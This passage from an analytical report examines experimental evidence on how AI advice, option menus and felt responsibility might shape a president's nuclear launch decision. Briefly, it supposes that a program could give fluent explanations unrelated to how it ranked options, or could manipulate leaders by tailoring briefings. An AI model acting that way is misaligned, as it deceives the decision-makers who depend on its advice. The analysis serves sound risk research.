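The larger experiments did not find a consistent preference for machines either. The West Point cadets switched 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% of the time after advice from a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In the original survey, people were more likely to switch for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more likely to switch for the AI when the adviser was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished program to make fewer mistakes than a badly trained person.

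Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. If so, keeping AI out of the briefing would not stop a president from deferring, because the head of Strategic Command already recommends an option. Training that warned leaders only about machines would also fail to address deference to human advisers.

It still matters whether the advice comes from a person or a program. The president can ask a general why one option ranks first and hear any doubt in the answer. A program might be unable to explain its ranking, or might give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the ranking. Replacing a general's recommendation with an equally persuasive one from a program could do harm if the program's mistakes were harder to notice.

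### Two simulations of nuclear crises

In an experiment for an unpublished undergraduate thesis, 113 people faced a situation much like Petrov's. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each of five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons, and decided whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI using the same indicators.

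In the first four crises, participants learned afterwards whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, which was the test, the indicators suggested a fairly low risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| What participants had | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| An AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

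The reliable AI more than tripled the launch rate, but one earlier mistake removed almost all of that effect. The life-support experiment had a similar result.

These results should carry little weight by themselves. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the extra launches came from fewer than ten people. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. No participant received advice from a human analyst, so the same number might have launched if a person had given the warning. Participants also knew they could not start a real war.

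*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. Former military advisers, behavioural scientists, policy specialists and technology developers worked in groups through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they had only ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. In the second, they also faced deepfakes, cyberattacks and misinformation made by AI. In the third, a program also warned them where bias might affect their decisions.

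Participants welcomed the AI's output when it fitted what their group already believed, and tended to set it aside when it did not. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Few groups described asking what the model assumed or how they would notice if it was wrong, though some participants complained that they did not know what it was trying to achieve.

Pogrebna and Paul do not say how many people took part or how often they accepted the AI's advice. Much of their report consists of participants' informed opinions about what leaders would do in a real crisis, rather than measurements of behaviour. But the participants knew more about security policy than most people in the other experiments.

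The thesis and workshop findings seem to conflict. Many people in the thesis experiment followed an AI that contradicted the other evidence, while the workshop groups ignored an AI that contradicted them. Differences in confidence may explain this. The thesis participants were mostly non-experts working alone with unfamiliar data, and they had just watched the AI get four crises right. The workshop groups had firm views about how adversaries behave. Pogrebna and Paul report that participants expected people to resist an AI that challenged them, but thought people who were already unsure of themselves might rely on it.

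If that is right, a president's response to the AI would depend partly on what he or she believed before the call. A president who expected an attack might accept a false warning at once and doubt a later message that there was no attack, while one who thought an attack impossible might dismiss a real warning.

### How a leader differs from a cadet

Horowitz and Kahn did not test leaders. They chose an aircraft identification task partly because low-ranking personnel would do it, rather than "elites working in the White House". They also cite research suggesting that the public is often a good guide to elites when there is no reason to expect the two to differ. A president facing a nuclear alarm differs from their participants in some ways that should increase deference to AI and others that should reduce it.

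Experience with a particular system should reduce deference to it. Petrov knew the weaknesses of his satellites, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on their AI. Political experience may teach a leader to question confident advisers, but not to recognise a faulty sensor reading. A leader who has heard a few briefings about AI and used a chatbot might be near the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people were most likely to switch. This is a guess, and the differences along the curve were small.

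Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more optimistic about the value of experience. They argue that people with good character and well-trained judgement can use an AI responsibly without understanding how it works inside, as long as they know roughly what it can do. In their example, a security system wrongly labels an unarmed person as a threat, but someone checks the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy.

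Wood and Rebera's argument is philosophical, and they do not test it. Their example also depends on the video, which lets a person with good judgement see the mistake. A president who hears that satellites have detected missiles has nothing similar to look at. The argument applies better to the warning officers, who can compare several sensors.

### Distrust of machines

Some leaders will dislike or distrust AI, which should make them less likely to defer to it. More of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree. The cadets also followed wrong advice less often than the public did. This fits the idea that distrust reduces mistakes, although the regression showed no clear link between people's attitudes to AI and their mistakes.

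A leader's stated opinion of AI may be a poor guide to how he or she would respond to its advice. In Tossell's study, the robot changed about as many cadets' minds as the human adviser did. Yet one cadet advised by the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and several others made similar comments. No cadet with the human adviser questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

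Distrust can also cause mistakes. An AI might correctly report that a warning came from a faulty chip. A president who rejected the report because a machine made it would be showing algorithm aversion, and could launch missiles in response to a false alarm.

### Stakes and fear

People generally become more sceptical of AI as the stakes rise. According to the review of earlier research in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, they trust it more with jobs such as sorting data than with healthcare or criminal justice. A president would probably also put much more effort into a decision than someone filling in a survey. Both points suggest that a president would defer to AI less than survey respondents do.

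However, effort helps only if people have something to check and time to check it. The engine-fire study showed that professional training does not guarantee that people will check.

The stakes are also high whether a president believes an attack warning or dismisses it. A patient who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually ask for a second test, but a president who doubts a warning may believe that waiting would mean losing the country's land-based missiles. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop thought that leaders would worry more about failing to respond to a real attack than about responding to a false one. If so, high stakes could make a president more suspicious of AI in general but more willing to believe an attack warning.

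Leaders may also be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than survey respondents, whose choices are hypothetical. This would lead them to reject more recommendations to strike, but it would not help them recognise which ones were mistaken. A president who badly wanted to avoid a launch might be too quick to accept an AI's advice that a real attack was a false alarm.

Fear could have a similarly uneven effect. The experiments could put participants under time pressure, but could not make them believe that their families might die within half an hour. Shanahan expects extreme stress to increase trust in machines, but the crew of the Vincennes, who were under real attack, misread accurate data to fit the threat they expected. Fear might therefore increase deference to an AI that reports an attack and reduce deference to one that does not. Pogrebna and Paul's participants expected ambiguous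 signals to have a similar effect, because leaders would interpret them to fit what they already believed.

### One decision and no feedback

Each person in the aircraft test made ten decisions, and the results are averages over thousands of rounds. A president would probably face this decision only once. An 8% chance of following wrong advice might be acceptable when later decisions can make up for mistakes, but a mistaken nuclear launch could not be undone.

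A president would have only one decision to make, which could increase or reduce deference to the AI. People who supervise a reliable machine for months may stop paying attention, and a president would not have had time for that to happen. But a president would also not have seen the machine fail in real use, and would probably defer more as a result.

The review just mentioned describes people turning against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans on average. Without feedback, a leader would have no such reason to lose faith in a system, whether it was good or bad, and would have to depend on what other people said about it. The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" suggests that these assurances could matter a great deal.

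Exercises could give a leader some of the missing experience, but only if they included cases in which the AI system was wrong. A president who had only seen the system work in exercises would trust it more in a real crisis without understanding any better how it might fail.

### The people in between

In all these experiments, participants dealt with the adviser directly and knew whether it was a machine. A program's output could reach a president through several members of staff, so he or she may not know that a machine produced it.

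This should reduce the number of mistakes that reach the president, because trained staff can reject bad output first. The results from cadets apply more directly to these officers than to the president, because the officers will have had similar training, may use the software themselves, and have many tasks with answers they can check. If they behave as the cadets did, they will catch most obvious errors but let some through. They might let more through if the system has a good record or the evidence is hard to inspect.

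The president could be more likely to accept the remaining mistakes when staff present them. The experiments on human advisers suggest that the president would be about as likely to follow a general's advice as a machine's, and real rank and a long working relationship could make the general more persuasive. A president who distrusted AI would also have no reason to suspect a number that seemed to come from the general.

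## Does choosing from a prepared list change the choice?

A list of options can influence a president even without a recommendation. Suppose the decision aid in the invented case stops ranking the three strikes and shows only what each would do, using the figures from the earlier scoring example.

| Option | Estimated deaths | Adversary's remaining nuclear weapons destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 50% |
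| B | 2 million | 70% |
| C | 9 million | 75% |

Somebody chooses which strikes to list and how to describe them, and such details can change what people choose. This influence remains even when the president seems free to weigh deaths against military effect.

### How a list steers without a recommendation

The simplest way to steer a choice is to leave an option off the list. This one omits waiting for the radars, attacking with conventional weapons and calling the adversary's leader. The president can ask for any of these, but first has to think of them while on the phone with a general and with only twelve minutes left.

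The range of options affects which one looks moderate. Option B sits between a smaller strike and a much larger one, option C, and people who are unsure often choose the middle option. If planners replaced C with a strike smaller than B that killed 20,000 people, B would become the most extreme option on the list.

A poor option can also make another option look better, which psychologists call the decoy effect. A decoy is worse than one option in every respect, but worse than the others only in some respects. For example, suppose option D kills three million people and destroys 65% of the weapons. B kills fewer people and destroys more weapons, so it is better than D on both measures. A kills fewer people than D but also destroys fewer weapons, so neither is clearly better. If the decoy effect occurs, adding D leads more people to choose B over A, because B is clearly better than D and A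 is not.

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Most employees stay in a pension scheme that enrols them automatically, even though they can leave. In the American system, the default is not to launch. A screen could weaken that default by showing option B as already selected and prompting the president to confirm it, as could a general who described doing nothing as a decision to lose the missiles.

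The order of the options may matter too. Readers often pay most attention to the first item on a page, while listeners may best remember the last thing they heard. A president reading the options on a screen might therefore lean towards the first, and a president hearing them by telephone towards the last, but it would be rash to rely on that prediction in a real crisis.

Planners also choose how to express the numbers. In a country of 100 million people, they can say that option B "kills two million" or "spares 98% of the population", and that it "destroys 70%" of the adversary's weapons or "leaves 30%" for a counterattack. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2023) describes a prominence effect, in which people facing a hard choice may pick whichever option is better on one prominent attribute and pay little attention to the rest. A screen that put the number of weapons destroyed in the largest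 type would favour C, and one that emphasised deaths would favour A.

These effects can work in opposite directions, so we cannot use them to predict which strike a president would choose. *Behavioral economics and nuclear weapons* (2016) similarly concluded that behavioral economics as a whole did not yet offer "a coherent and predictive model" on which to base nuclear strategy. Tests that use nuclear scenarios are therefore more useful than general findings about shoppers.

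### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, designed the virtual-reality simulation mentioned earlier. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected data from September to December 2021. In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes what it was like to take part.

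The participant sits at the president's desk until a siren sounds and an officer leads the way to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and officials are highly confident the missiles are heading for the United States, probably for its missile silos. About two million Americans would die. While one voice explains this, another talks about evacuation by helicopter. By the time a general from Strategic Command told Borger to watch the clock, it showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The general warned him that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if the clock reached zero without a decision.

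A military aide then laid out three strikes. A "limited" attack on missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. A "full-scale" attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest option added war industries and the Russian leadership, and would kill 30 to 45 million. This list is much like the one in the invented case, with three strikes of increasing size and no option to wait.

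Borger asked whether hackers could have caused the alarm, and his aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three options, waited until the first missiles had landed and proved that the attack was real, and then ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons. Participants could therefore go beyond the list, but few seem to have done so. Kütt told Borger that the great majority had chosen one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond".

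Accounts of the launch rate differ. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes on an interview with Weiner, puts it at two-thirds. The remaining third is hard to reconcile with Kütt's statement that "very few" did not launch. The two accounts may describe different groups of participants, since Kütt was speaking in 2021, or they may classify delayed responses like Borger's differently. Neither separates the students from the professionals. For *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of what participants did and said with a university data archive. A careful count from those transcripts would be better evidence than either summary.

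Participants told the researchers they had wanted more information but felt pressure to decide anyway. Weiner thought some had picked an option "just because they want to be over". She also told Riles that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and habits, and protect military assets instead of putting human survival first. That priority resembles the prominence effect, because the general and the clock both drew attention to the land-based missiles.

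The menu may not be what made people launch, because the missing "wait" option was only one source of pressure. Borger also faced a countdown, a general who seemed to blame him for hesitating, and an aide who asked how he could face the country if he failed to respond. To isolate the menu's effect, researchers would need to change only the list and keep everything else the same. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Weiner at Stanford, says the project included one experiment and two controlled observations. It concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes, which is a broader claim than one about menus.

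The designers wanted to influence opinion as well as study behaviour. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* quotes Weiner as hoping to "raise awareness about the dangers of current US nuclear policy". Global Zero, which helped pay for the project, campaigns to remove land-based missiles. The simulation therefore represents a particularly bad case, though not an unrealistic one, since Blair reported that real exercises have left the president without the key advisers.

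### What happens when the list includes "don't launch"

Weiner tested the missing option more directly in a survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list included that option than when it gave only strikes with different death tolls. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. In the invented case, those would be presidents who ordered option A because nobody had mentioned waiting.

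Weiner infers that these people had wanted to decline all along but did not think to ask for an option that was not on the list. That inference depends on whether the people who saw only strikes knew they could refuse. If the survey required them to pick a strike, the result would show only that they could not choose an option they weren't given. Seeing "don't launch" on the list may also have reassured participants that refusing was a respectable answer. That would still be an effect of the list, but a different one from reminding them of an option they had forgotten.

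Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente give a similar summary of the finding in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, saying that many people choose "no launch" when it is explicit and that most choose some form of retaliation when it is absent. They also list an unpublished manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Kause, Post and Kütt on how the set of options affects decisions in a nuclear crisis, which probably reports the same work. Without published percentages, the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

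### What happens when the list gains a smaller strike

The fullest evidence on menus of options in nuclear decisions comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026). In 2024 they asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a war that began when Iran sank an American aircraft carrier. In this scenario, the United States would eventually win on the ground, but a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and save American troops.

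In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, participants in Group A first chose between continuing the ground war and a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Group B had the same choice, except that the strike would kill two million. Later in the survey, both groups learned that the military had revised its plan and could now hit either of two locations. Everyone then chose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. Participants read in a mock news story, included in the paper's supplement, that the military's report did not recommend any course of action.

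The table covers about 1,230 people in each group. It leaves out a version of the scenario in which the strike would save only some of the troops.

| Share who chose | Group A (saw the smaller strike first) | Group B (saw the larger strike first) |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike, with one strike on the list | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| The smaller strike, with both on the list | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| The larger strike, with both on the list | 4.0% | 5.1% |
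| Either strike, with both on the list | 32.2% | 40.0% |

In Group B, support for using a nuclear weapon rose by about 12 percentage points once the list included a smaller strike. Of the 888 people who had first preferred the ground war, 169 (19%) switched to the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians. One participant described it as "kind of like a bargain".

Part of this increase is reasonable, because someone might consistently believe that saving the troops justifies 100,000 deaths but not two million. That person would reject the only strike on Group B's first list and accept the smaller one when it appeared. In Group A, 31.6% accepted the smaller strike when it was the only one available, so if preferences had been fixed, support in Group B should have risen to about 32%. It rose to 40% instead.

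The remaining eight points are more worrying. By the second question both groups had the same three options, and the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random. With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, so it probably came from what each group had seen first. Group B may have felt relieved to find something less terrible than two million deaths. Many people in Group A had already turned down the smaller strike and may have wanted to be consistent. A president who first hears about option C, and then hears that planners have found option B, might judge B more favorably than a president who hears about B first.

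Before the paper came out, Scientific American called this result a decoy effect. Slovic and colleagues say in the published article that it was not one, because the strike they added for Group B was the better of the two. Group A does test for a decoy effect, because its second list added a worse strike. A strong decoy effect would have increased the smaller strike's share, but that share fell slightly. Thirty-nine people moved to the smaller strike from the ground war, while 45 moved up to the larger strike. Another 36 moved from the smaller strike to the ground war, apparently because seeing both death tolls together made some of them reconsider. Some of those who wanted the larger strike wrote that Iran deserved punishment, so for them it was not a decoy. These results give little reason to think that planners could get a leader to choose option B just by listing a worse strike beside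 it.

When people saw only one death toll, killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support by just four points. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. When people saw both death tolls together, they preferred the less deadly strike by about seven to one. So if the estimated death toll for option B turned out to be far too low, correcting it might hardly affect a president considering B alone. The correction would matter much more if it changed how B compared with A.

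Participants were more sensitive to American deaths. Support for the smaller strike was about 14% when the scenario gave no figure for troop losses, 21% when it predicted 100 deaths and 50% when it predicted 40,000. The researchers ran the version without a figure a month after the others, so comparisons with it are a little weaker. They also found more support for saving 8,000 soldiers when this reduced losses to zero than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000.

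People who rated it important that 100,000 deaths were "somehow better" than two million were about 46 points more likely to support the smaller strike. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and Peterson (2025) also found that people's written reasons for their choices were related to this comparison. But in the 2026 surveys people rated their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made on other grounds.

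The exact percentages are a poor guide to what presidents would choose, because participants were answering an online survey for a small payment and support varies between studies. When 20,000 American lives were at stake, about 46% of the participants in 2024 preferred the smaller strike and 36% the larger one. In the 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino that inspired the scenario, the figures were around 56% and 48%. Comparisons within the newer study are more informative, because its participants differed only in what the researchers showed them.

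The scenario also differs from the invented case because Iran had not launched nuclear weapons and nobody had to decide within minutes. In Feaver's terms, this was a crisis in which the president wakes up the military. The results are therefore better evidence about a president considering nuclear use in a long war than about one who has just heard an attack warning.

### Presidents' lists before AI

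Planners narrowed presidents' choices long before anyone proposed using AI. The first unified American nuclear war plan, completed in 1960, contained several options but offered very little choice, because the options differed mainly in how long the forces had had to get ready. All of them involved an enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed John F. Kennedy in 1961, he said the plan was designed to be carried out as a whole.

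Richard Nixon was also unhappy with the lack of smaller options, and in 1974 he signed a directive to prepare them. This gave later presidents an alternative to a massive attack if they decided to use nuclear weapons. But the surveys suggest that the option of a smaller strike may make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons in the first place. No president has used one since 1945, so we do not know how the two effects compare in practice.

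Borger argues that whoever shortens the list has enormous power, and that this person comes from the military, with no diplomats, politicians or ethicists involved. The first point is sound, but the second goes too far, because civilian guidance and legal review play a part in preparing the plans. Still, a president in a crisis sees only the strikes that remain after this process, and may not know what planners rejected or why, particularly if an earlier administration gave the guidance.

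Leaders have also refused options on the list. Slovic and colleagues point out that American leaders weighed nuclear strikes in Korea and Vietnam, sometimes describing them as the lesser evil, but held back despite heavy losses. Those leaders remembered Hiroshima and had weeks or months to think.

### When a computer suggests the options

All these nuclear studies used menus that people had written. The closest test of machine-made options comes from airline flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked airline pilots to find new routes around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out consequences such as fuel use. In another, the computer found a route within limits the pilots set. A more automated version suggested a route without being asked.

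Pilots who received a suggested route from the computer were more likely to accept a poor one than pilots who had to work out a route themselves. Seeing the computer's suggestion early seems to have influenced both how they examined the weather and which route they chose. A mediocre suggestion could have this effect even if the computer reported every fact correctly.

The pilots' choice is fairly similar to a president's, since pilots have to trade safety against fuel and delay. An aid that began with three finished strike plans could discourage a president from asking what he or she wanted to achieve. But pilots can recognise a bad route on a weather map from experience, and a president has no comparable experience with nuclear targets. The pilots also did not face a general, a siren or an incoming attack. The experiment supports the idea that machine-made options can narrow people's thinking,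 but we cannot infer from it how often this would happen to a head of state.

### What would AI add?

Human planners can already produce every effect described so far, so any case for treating AI differently has to be based on what AI would change. What follows is inference, because the nuclear experiments did not test menus made by AI.

If AI revised the list during a war, as Vaddi imagines, new options could arrive while the president was still deciding. Suppose the president is considering a strike that would kill two million people when the AI produces one that would kill 200,000. The new strike might be an improvement, but it would also repeat the sequence Group B went through, in which a less terrible option arrived after a worse one and more people accepted a nuclear strike. The president might stop asking whether to launch and think only about how much better the new strike is.

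The numbers might also look more certain than they are. "1,987,400 deaths" sounds more like a measurement than "about two million" does, even if both come from the same rough calculation. The Nuclear Biscuit at least gave its participants wide ranges. In the Iran surveys, one person accepted the smaller strike because it would kill five Iranians for every American it saved. If the strike would really have killed three times as many Iranians, the ratio would have been fifteen to one, and that person might have refused.

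A program could also tailor the list to a particular leader. In the Iran surveys, the most punitive participants, measured by their views on matters such as the death penalty, supported strikes almost five times as often as the least punitive. Women supported strikes more often than men when the scenario gave a figure for American deaths, but less often when it did not. The same presentation therefore affects people differently, and software that had analysed a president's speeches and past decisions might identify which number to put first. Good human advisers also tailor their briefings, and Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could manipulate leaders without meaning to. Software could manipulate a leader without any adviser noticing, for example if its developers had trained it to write briefings that leaders rated highly.

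The criteria for leaving options out may be harder to discover than the criteria for ranking them. Suppose the software discards any action that would destroy less than 60% of the adversary's remaining weapons. It would remove option A, which would destroy 50%, and waiting, which would destroy none. The president would see only B and C and may reasonably conclude that the smallest available strike kills two million people. An official who checked the figures for B and C would find nothing wrong with them. A human planner could apply the same rule, but the president could more easily question a planner than a program.

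The best argument for AI here is that it could add options that planners overlook, such as a message to the adversary or a way to protect some forces while waiting for better information. Weiner's experiment suggests that adding even one option to the list can change what people choose.

A longer list leaves less time to consider each option. If the president had seven minutes and the software offered 20 options, each would get 21 seconds, with no time for questions. Somebody, or another program, would have to shorten the list again. The choice also depends on which options the software adds. Offering an explicit choice not to launch led more people to hold back, while offering a smaller strike led more people to use a nuclear weapon. If the software added five small strikes and no option to wait, the president would have more options than before and might be more likely to launch.

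## Does advice from a machine make people feel less responsible?

A president who orders option B might still feel that the planners and the machine made the decision. Most of the evidence about that feeling comes from laboratory experiments in which people steered simulated aircraft, gave each other electric shocks or operated imaginary drones.

How far an experiment applies to a president depends on whether the machine in it advised, decided or acted. People still have a choice when a machine advises them, but they only carry out its decision when it decides, and only watch when it acts. A leader choosing from a menu of options is receiving advice. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan similarly distinguish machines that advise people from machines that serve as their partners or delegates. They worry more about partners and delegates, which can let people profit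 from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves.

### How researchers measure the feeling

The simplest way to measure how responsible people feel is to ask them, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. But people know which answers look good. Someone who has just hurt another person may claim little responsibility to avoid blame, while a leader may claim all of it because leaders are supposed to.

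Many researchers therefore add a measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time when they acted freely. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds, the participant might guess 400 after a free choice and 460 after an involuntary movement. Researchers treat the shorter guess as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants are unlikely to know which guess would make them look better, so they have little reason to adjust their estimates.

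Critics doubt that binding measures agency. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Marc Buehner found that people also perceived a shortened delay when a machine pressed the button. He concluded that the effect comes from believing that one event caused another. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues found similar binding when people only watched a virtual hand press a button. If the critics are right, a longer estimate of the delay means that the press and the tone seemed less connected, but the person may have felt just as much agency.

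Even if binding does measure sense of agency, the experiments cover delays of up to a few seconds, whereas a president's missiles would take many minutes to arrive. Ratings bear more directly on whether a president would feel responsible for the deaths. When the two measures disagree, as they often do in the experiments that follow, the ratings are the better guide, although some people will report what they think they ought to feel.

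### Handing over more of the flying

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at flying. Participants watched their simulated aircraft follow a planned route. When another aircraft got in the way, either the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to engage it. The researchers gave these three tasks to the automation one at a time.

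| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Entered it | Engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Machine | Person | Person |
| Third | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Highest | Machine | Machine | Machine |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the command being engaged and a message showing whether it had worked. After nine manoeuvres at one level of automation, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused them, from 0 to 3. With each step up in automation, they judged the delay to be longer and gave a lower rating. The delay estimates rose with automation when the true delay was 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, but not when it was 0.75 seconds.

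The lower ratings were largely accurate, because at the highest level the participants had done nothing and were right to say they had caused little. The question was also about causing a manoeuvre, and nobody was harmed, so the answers measure sense of agency more than felt responsibility.

None of the four levels was pure advice. From the second level up, the machine chose the heading and the participant carried it out. At the third level, the participant only pressed a button to engage a prepared command. That resembles a president confirming an option already selected on the screen more than one comparing three strike options.

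Help from a machine can also strengthen people's sense of agency. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) describe a game in which people moved a dot with controls that responded late. Players felt more in control when a computer carried out only their correct commands than when it carried out all of them. Pagliari and colleagues point out that this feeling can be an illusion. A president might likewise feel in command because a decision aid made the crisis seem orderly, even though the software had removed half the options.

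### Obeying orders

Experiments on obedience show how far felt responsibility can fall when people have no choice. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* by Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), volunteers took turns as agent and victim. The agent could press a key that harmed the victim and earned the agent money, or another key that did neither. The harm was a loss of money in some groups and a painful electric shock in others. The agent chose freely in one part of the experiment, while in the other an experimenter stood beside her and ordered her to press a particular key.

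Agents estimated the delay between key press and tone at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose and 437 when they obeyed. In a second experiment, which used only shocks, 20 participants also rated their responsibility. Their ratings averaged 87% when they chose freely, 35% when they followed orders and 18% when their movement was passive.

The experimenter's orders to spare the victim changed the agent's time estimates about as much as orders to cause harm did. Caspar and colleagues infer that taking orders changes how people experience their actions in general, so "I was only obeying orders" may be more than an excuse invented afterwards.

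The experiment involved no machine, and it used orders, which are much stronger than advice. Nobody can order a president to launch. The result is useful mainly for showing how far compulsion can lower people's sense of responsibility. Even under orders, participants assigned themselves some responsibility.

### Giving orders

A president gives the order and others carry it out. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested whether the responsibility that people lose when they obey passes to the person in command. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent either chose for herself whether to shock the victim or obeyed the commander's decision each time. The agent earned five euro cents for each shock, and the commander earned the same for each one she ordered.

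| Role | Responsibility rating | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent obeying | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander only watching | not given | 475 ms |

When commanders gave an order, they said they felt almost as responsible as when they chose and pressed the key themselves, and the difference could have been due to chance. But they judged the delay to be about the same whether they had ordered the action or only watched it.

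Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders knew they should feel responsible and said so, although they may have felt it less. They also raise a simpler possible explanation for the time estimates. Commanders spoke while agents pressed a key, so the weaker binding may only reflect the lack of a hand movement. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key. This did not settle the question, because commanders and agents were now timing different intervals, so the researchers could not compare their estimates directly.

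If the ratings are right, giving an order from a distance reduces a leader's sense of responsibility only slightly. Truman's insistence that the final decision on the atomic bomb was his fits this pattern, but it also fits the worry that leaders say what their role requires. The commanders in the experiment had no adviser, though. The experiment shows how felt responsibility changes between the commander and the person who carries out the order, whereas an AI that recommends a strike would affect the leader before any order was given.

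### Cadets with an AI adviser

Three experiments with military participants come closest to the president's position, because the machine only informed or advised them. In the earliest, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. They saw a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill up to 30 allies nearby.

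A cadet could work out the less deadly choice from the numbers. If an attack exposed 20 allies to a 40% chance of death each, it would kill eight on average, so it was better to accept the loss of five. At a 10% chance, the attack would kill two on average and was the better choice.

Each cadet worked under three conditions. In one, they saw only a visual marker of the danger zone. In another, they also saw a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. In the third, a program recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses, without showing how it reached that recommendation. After each block of 45 trials, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from -100 (not responsible at all) to 100 (entirely responsible).

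Felt responsibility averaged 84 with the simple marker, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Chance could explain the difference between the last two, but both were clearly lower than the first. The risk scale made no recommendation, so displaying processed information may be enough to lower felt responsibility. If so, removing the ranking from a president's decision aid might not fully preserve the president's sense of responsibility.

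Binding did not change significantly from one level of help to the next. The same cadets rated all three conditions, so they may have guessed what the researchers expected, which could have exaggerated the fall in the ratings.

The time-pressure experiment described earlier also included ratings on this scale. Participants saw the details of each case, then received the AI's recommendation and made their decision. Salatino and colleagues found an average rating of 75 without the AI and 69 with it. The four-second deadline also lowered ratings, from 73 to 71. Participants gave each rating after seeing a picture of the outcome of their decision, so luck may have influenced their answers.

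The same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) compared an AI that leaned towards attacking with one that leaned towards restraint. Both influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and cadets rated themselves less responsible with either AI than with none. The drop in felt responsibility therefore does not seem to depend on whether the AI leans towards violence. A president might feel less responsible for waiting if an AI had recommended it.

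Binding is also a poor basis for predictions about a head of state, because this kind of measure moved in opposite directions in two similar tasks. In the 2023 experiment, cadets showed weaker binding in the morally difficult trials than in the easy ones. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult trials.

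The next table puts the ratings on a common scale from 0 to 100. The questions and participants differed between rows, so only large differences in the ratings are informative.

| Experiment | What the other party did | Choosing without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues (2016) | A person gave orders | 87 | 35 |
| Caspar and colleagues (2018) | A person gave orders | 89 | 41 |
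| Salatino and colleagues (2023) | A program showed the risk | 92 | 86 |
| Salatino and colleagues (2023) | A program recommended a choice | 92 | 79 |
| Salatino and colleagues (2025) | A program recommended a choice | 88 | 85 |

Orders reduced people's sense of responsibility by about 50 points, while advice from a program reduced it by 3 to 13 points. Cadets who received a recommendation still considered themselves mostly responsible. The obedience experiments are therefore not evidence of how an AI adviser would affect a president's sense of responsibility.

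### When the partner is a machine

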